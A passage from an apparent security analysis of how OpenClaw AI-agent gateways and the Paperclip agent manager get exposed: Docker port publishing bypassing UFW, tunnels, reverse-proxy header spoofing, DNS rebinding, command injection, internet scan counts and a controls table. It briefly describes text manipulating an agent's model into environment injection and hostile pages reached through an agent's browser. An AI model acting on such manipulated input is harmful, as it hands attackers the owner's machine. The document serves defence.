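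Published accounts disagree about whether OpenClaw listens on 0.0.0.0 or localhost by default. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, which covers a scan by SecurityScorecard, reports that the default is 0.0.0.0 and repeats SecurityScorecard's view that it should be localhost. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that the default is already localhost.

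In early 2026, Censys found that OpenClaw binds to localhost by default, while Samer, in *40,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed, And the Number Is Growing*, blamed Docker for the exposed gateways. Each is right about some installations. As of October 2026, OpenClaw binds to localhost by default on an ordinary computer, but it binds to 0.0.0.0 if it detects that it is in a container and the owner hasn't chosen a setting. The default probably differed in the same way in early 2026.

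In a container, the gateway binds to 0.0.0.0 by default because a container has its own localhost, and even the host machine can't reach a program that listens only there. Binding to 0.0.0.0 lets other containers on the same network connect, but it doesn't put the gateway on the internet. To do that, someone normally has to publish the port, which tells Docker to pass traffic from the host to the container. OpenClaw's standalone image does not publish any port by itself.

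Docker's own default then matters. According to Docker's *Port publishing and mapping*, a published port accepts traffic at any address on the host unless the owner names one. The two settings below differ by a single address:

```
-p 18789:18789             (any address on the host)
-p 127.0.0.1:18789:18789   (only the host itself)
```

Someone who follows a typical Docker tutorial on a rented server will use the first form and put the gateway on the public internet, probably without meaning to. OpenClaw won't start on anything but localhost unless the owner has configured authentication, so strangers would at least have to log in.

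A program can also mishandle the address it listens on. OpenClaw has a local server, or relay, for its Chrome extension. According to GitLab's *GHSA-qw99-grcx-4pvm* (2026), the relay's code treated 0.0.0.0 as equivalent to localhost, so an owner who supplied that address could make the relay listen on every network interface. Version 2026.2.12 fixed this. Websites can still reach a gateway that is correctly bound to localhost, because they connect through the owner's browser.

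### Firewalls and Docker's published ports

A firewall accepts or drops traffic according to rules about addresses and ports. If a gateway has to be on a local network, OpenClaw recommends a firewall that admits only a short list of source addresses.

On Linux servers, many owners use a tool called UFW (Uncomplicated Firewall). An owner can tell UFW to deny port 18789, see the rule in its list, and still have a gateway that anyone can reach. Virtua Cloud's *Fix Docker Bypassing UFW* explains how this happens when the gateway runs in a container:

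1. A packet for port 18789 arrives at the server's public address.
2. Docker's rules change the packet's destination to the container.
3. Linux now treats the packet as traffic to pass on, and checks it against the rules for forwarded traffic.
4. UFW's deny rule is among the rules for traffic that ends at the server itself, so Linux never applies it.

Docker sets aside the `DOCKER-USER` chain for the owner's rules, which Linux checks before Docker's own rules accept a packet. OpenClaw publishes an example that admits private addresses and ordinary web ports and drops other new connections. It suits a server in a data centre better than a laptop, because every device on a shared office or café network also has a private address and would be admitted. The example covers only IPv4, the older form of internet address. If Docker also uses IPv6, the owner needs a matching set of rules, or the gateway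 may still be reachable over IPv6.

Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* warns that turning off Docker's handling of the firewall will probably break the containers' networking. Without replacement rules, turning it off also leaves all of the containers' ports open to the local network. If only the gateway's own machine needs to reach it, publishing the port on 127.0.0.1 is easier to get right than any of these rules.

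### Tunnels and private networks

An owner who wants to use the gateway from elsewhere can keep it on localhost and connect through an SSH tunnel, so that outsiders can see an SSH server but not the gateway. The SSH program on the owner's laptop listens on a local port, encrypts whatever arrives, and sends it to the gateway's machine, where the SSH server passes it to 127.0.0.1:18789.

OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* lists this first among five arrangements and recommends using the narrowest one that meets the need. The other four are Tailscale Serve, a direct binding to a private network, a proxy with a company sign-in, and exposure to the public internet, which the runbook reserves for rare cases.

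A tunnel opens a port on the laptop's localhost, so a website in the laptop's browser can try to connect to it just as it could to a local gateway. The tunneled connection also reaches the gateway from the gateway's own machine, so the gateway presumably treats it as leniently as it treats local programs, including approving new devices automatically. This leniency is less serious than it sounds, because a thief who can log in to the gateway's account over SSH could usually read the token from a file.

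Tailscale creates a private network among devices that the owner has enrolled. With Tailscale Serve, the gateway stays on localhost and Tailscale forwards connections to it from those devices. By default, the Control UI doesn't require a token for these connections. Tailscale adds the user's name to the request, and OpenClaw checks with the Tailscale program on its own machine that the device's address belongs to that user. The HTTP interface still uses the gateway's normal login settings.

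Logging in with a Tailscale identity replaces a secret that can leak with an identity that Tailscale checks, which is worthwhile for many owners. But OpenClaw warns that this method assumes the gateway's machine is trustworthy, and advises requiring a token if untrusted programs might run there. A lost phone can also still reach the gateway until the owner removes it from the network. Tailscale's Funnel feature, by contrast, publishes a service to the whole internet.

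### Proxies that make remote traffic look local

A reverse proxy is a web server that receives requests and forwards them to another program. Owners put one in front of a gateway to add encryption or a company login. If both run on the same machine, every request the proxy forwards reaches the gateway from 127.0.0.1, including requests from strangers on the internet. A gateway that trusts local connections would then trust all of these requests.

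Proxies add a header, usually `X-Forwarded-For`, that contains the visitor's real address. But visitors can send the same header with a false address. If the proxy adds the real address to the visitor's header instead of overwriting it, the gateway may read the false one. OpenClaw therefore tells owners to make the proxy overwrite the header.

The gateway now treats a forwarding header as evidence that a connection isn't local. If a proxy on the same machine sends one and the owner hasn't listed that proxy as trusted, a gateway configured with a token or password rejects the request. The owner then gets an error message and has to fix the configuration, which is much better than the gateway running and trusting every connection. Connections through a simpler forwarding program that adds no header would presumably still look local.

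In OpenClaw's trusted-proxy mode, the proxy signs people in and the gateway accepts the names it supplies. The owner has to configure the proxy to remove any identity headers that visitors send, and has to block every other path to the gateway's port so that nobody can bypass the proxy.

### Separate browsers, accounts and machines

Each browser profile keeps its own history, logins and site storage, so if the owner opens the Control UI only in a dedicated profile, the gateway token isn't in the profile used for everyday browsing. The malicious link in CVE-2026-25253 would then usually have opened a Control UI with no token to send. The protection fails if the owner pastes the link into a window of the dedicated profile, or if the operating system opens email links in the last-used profile and that was the dedicated one.

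A separate browser profile does not stop a website from connecting to localhost, because all profiles on a computer share its network connections. ClawJacked needed no stored token, so it would have worked from either profile.

Running the gateway under its own operating-system account has a similar limit. It reduces what an intruder gets, not who can connect over localhost.

Running the gateway on a separate machine gives more protection because the owner's everyday browser isn't there. Websites the owner visits can't reach the gateway through localhost unless a tunnel makes it available on the owner's laptop. If the agent has its own browser on the gateway's machine, however, a hostile page it opens could still try to connect through localhost.

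The gateway also has to run on a machine separate from other services. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that at the end of March, about half of the machines with exposed gateways also ran web servers, and thousands ran databases. One gateway was on a network storage device that also offered remote desktop access. Closing the gateway's port on such a machine hides the gateway from scans, but the agent can still reach the other services there.

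The runbook also warns against relying on prompts or session labels to keep apart people who don't fully trust one another.

### Checks after each change

The runbook's starting point is strict. The gateway listens only on localhost and requires a long random token, sessions other than the main one run in a sandbox, and the agent cannot run any commands, even harmless diagnostic ones. The owner then loosens one setting at a time and makes seven checks after each change to exposure:

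1. Run the deep version of OpenClaw's security audit again.
2. Confirm that an authorized client can connect.
3. Confirm that the gateway refuses an unauthorized sender or browser session.
4. Confirm that log views, console output and exports hide secrets, and keep the raw logs private.
5. Confirm that direct and group messages reach only the intended agent.
6. Confirm that powerful tools ask for approval or refuse to run.
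7. Write down any warnings that the owner has decided to accept.

The third check is the easiest to skip and probably the most useful. A gateway that admits everyone still works normally for its owner, so the owner won't notice the mistake in ordinary use.

None of the seven requires a test from outside the machine's own network, which is the only way to catch the problem with Docker and UFW. OpenClaw's firewall instructions include one, a scan of the machine's public address for open ports. This list should include that scan too, and the scan should cover IPv6 if the machine has an IPv6 address.

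If the owner finds that too many people can connect, the runbook's rollback steps include blocking all commands and shutting down any public forwarding. The rollback is much like OpenClaw's instructions for a suspected takeover.

### How many gateways strangers can reach

Several companies have scanned the internet for OpenClaw and published very different totals. Censys and the security company Hunt.io, in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), searched for the title of the Control UI page. SecurityScorecard began with titles and then searched for the favicon, the small icon on a browser tab. Constantinescu (2026) reported SecurityScorecard's later, much larger figure in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. Censys' most recent counts appear in Pogorelec (2026), *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, and Sabin (2026),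 *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*.

| Date in 2026 | Scan | Reported by | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys, page titles | Censys | 21,639 |
| Published 3 February | Hunt.io, page titles | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 17,470 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard, page titles | Techzine | 24,034 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard, favicons | Techzine | 40,214 |
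| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard, continuing scan | Constantinescu | Over 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys data, software label on four ports | CyberDesserts | 63,070 |
| 7 April | Censys, control panels | Pogorelec | 85,478 |
| July | Censys, control panels | Sabin | Over 54,000 |

The three counts by title are fairly close, given that the numbers were changing daily. Censys's own count had risen from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Its search covered the names Clawdbot and Moltbot but not OpenClaw, which the project had adopted two days earlier. This probably made little difference, since only 8.8% of the pages Hunt.io found had the new name.

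SecurityScorecard's total rose by two-thirds, to 40,214 instances, when it switched to counting by favicon. Of these, 23,505 had an active control panel, which is close to the title count. Much of the early disagreement therefore seems to come from what each company counted as an instance. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 40,214 instances were at 28,663 addresses, because one address can have several instances.

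The jump to 135,000 is harder to attribute to growth in the number of gateways. According to SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company found the first 40,000 within 24 hours of starting to scan, and the number kept rising. Constantinescu describes a sharp increase over counts reported the same day. Owners are unlikely to have put another 95,000 gateways online in a few hours, so the scan had presumably reached more of the internet.

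The difference between the 135,000 and the 63,070 from Censys data doesn't support CyberDesserts' conclusion that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. The query behind the second figure covered only four ports, and all but 65 of its results were on the default port. Hunt.io had found only 47.3% of its instances on that port, with most of the others on ports 80 and 443, where reverse proxies usually listen. A week after the supposed fall, Censys counted 85,478 control panels.

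The July figure is better evidence of a decline because it comes from the same company as April's and describes the same thing. It is more than a third lower. Owners may have moved their gateways behind private networks or stopped using them. But one company's numbers can also change with its methods. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) put the number of addresses with exposed AI tools in October 2025 at about 183,000, and the final report put it at 164,088.

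Other totals vary just as widely. For May, Cyera reports over 65,000 instances from the search engine Shodan and over 180,000 from its competitor ZoomEye. *ASTELD* repeats a figure of more than 500,000 from "live checks" in late March, about eight times what CyberDesserts found in the same days. *ASTELD* doesn't give the query, so readers can't tell what was counted. Tens of thousands of reachable control panels is a reasonable estimate for spring and summer, and a more exact number depends on what is counted.

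Strangers who can reach a gateway's login page cannot necessarily get in. Censys found that most of the instances it could load still prompted for a token, and Sabin notes that the July data do not establish whether attackers could exploit the systems. But a reachable page lets strangers try a stolen token or a flaw in the login itself. According to CyberDesserts, 9,993 addresses were probing OpenClaw's default port on 31 March, and the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs also use that port, so not all of the probes were targeting OpenClaw.

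The counts are also a poor measure of exposure on laptops. Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses and found that 98.6% belonged to cloud and hosting companies. Most exposed gateways are therefore on rented servers, where a published port is public unless something else blocks it.

### Paperclip, where the mode decided who could run commands

Paperclip is an open-source program for managing groups of AI agents, called companies. By design, it can start any command named in an agent's configuration, so anyone who can add an agent and wake it can run commands on the server. In *Breaking the Paperclip*, a report for Oasis Security, Layani describes two ways outsiders could do this, one in each of the program's deployment modes. In *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, Mascellino (2026) dates the research to 4 August.

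In Paperclip's authenticated mode, people sign in over a network. By default, anyone who could reach the server could create an account without confirming an email address, then approve their own request for a lasting API key. Only administrators could create a company, but anyone with such a key could import one, including its agents and the commands they would run. This flaw, CVE-2026-41679, has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0.

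The server required a login, but anyone could create an account, so the login did not reduce the number of people who could attack, as a private network or firewall would have. Version 2026.416.0 requires administrator rights to import a new company but still allows open registration. Layani advises operators to choose that setting deliberately.

The other mode, `local_trusted`, is the default for local development. In this mode, Paperclip listens only on localhost and treats every request as coming from an administrator. Just by being opened in the developer's browser, a website could use DNS rebinding to send Paperclip requests, import an agent and run a command with the developer's privileges. A firewall would not have stopped this, because the browser was already on the machine. Version 0.3.1 fixed the flaw by checking the name in each request's `Host` header, the same check that NemoClaw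 accidentally turned off in Ollama.

In both routes, Paperclip ran exactly the command in the configuration, so neither involved command injection. Paperclip also had a command injection flaw, listed in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Paperclipai/Server package*. A caller could put shell commands into a workspace's clean-up setting, and Paperclip would run them when it archived the workspace. In `local_trusted` mode, the caller needed no login.

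Moving Paperclip from a public server to a laptop would have protected an operator from the first attack but opened them to the second. Paperclip would no longer have been exposed to everyone on the internet, but it would have been exposed to every website the operator visited, including those run by strangers.

### Controls against four flaws

The table below shows how the controls affect four flaws in unpatched versions of OpenClaw: CVE-2026-24763 (environment injection), CVE-2026-25253 (token redirection), ClawJacked (browser access to localhost), and CVE-2026-25593 (missing login). "Narrows" means that fewer people can exploit the flaw or that it does less damage.

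No network control stops command injection or token theft, because a manipulated model can supply an environment variable from inside the gateway, and the owner's own browser sends the token out. For both, limiting exposure supplements the patch. It helps most when the gateway has no login, because an attacker then only needs to connect.

| Control | Environment injection | Token redirection | Browser access to localhost | Missing login |
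|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding to localhost | Narrows: keeps out remote users, but not text that manipulates the model | Narrows: the token leaks, but the thief cannot connect directly | Leaves untouched | Narrows to programs and browsers on the machine |
| Firewall | Narrows to users at permitted addresses | Narrows: the thief needs a permitted address | Leaves untouched | Narrows to permitted addresses and the machine itself |
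| SSH tunnel or private network | Narrows to users with access to it | Narrows: the thief needs access to it too | Leaves untouched, and a tunnel adds the laptop's browser | Narrows to people with access to it and the machine itself |
| Reverse proxy with its own login | Narrows to users who pass that login | Narrows: the thief needs that login too | Leaves untouched | Narrows to people who pass that login and the machine itself |
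| Separate browser profile | Leaves untouched | Narrows: most links open where there is no token | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |
| Separate operating-system account | Narrows the damage | Narrows the damage | Narrows the damage | Narrows the damage |
| Separate machine | Narrows the damage | Narrows the damage | Stops it if no browser can reach that machine's localhost | Narrows the damage |
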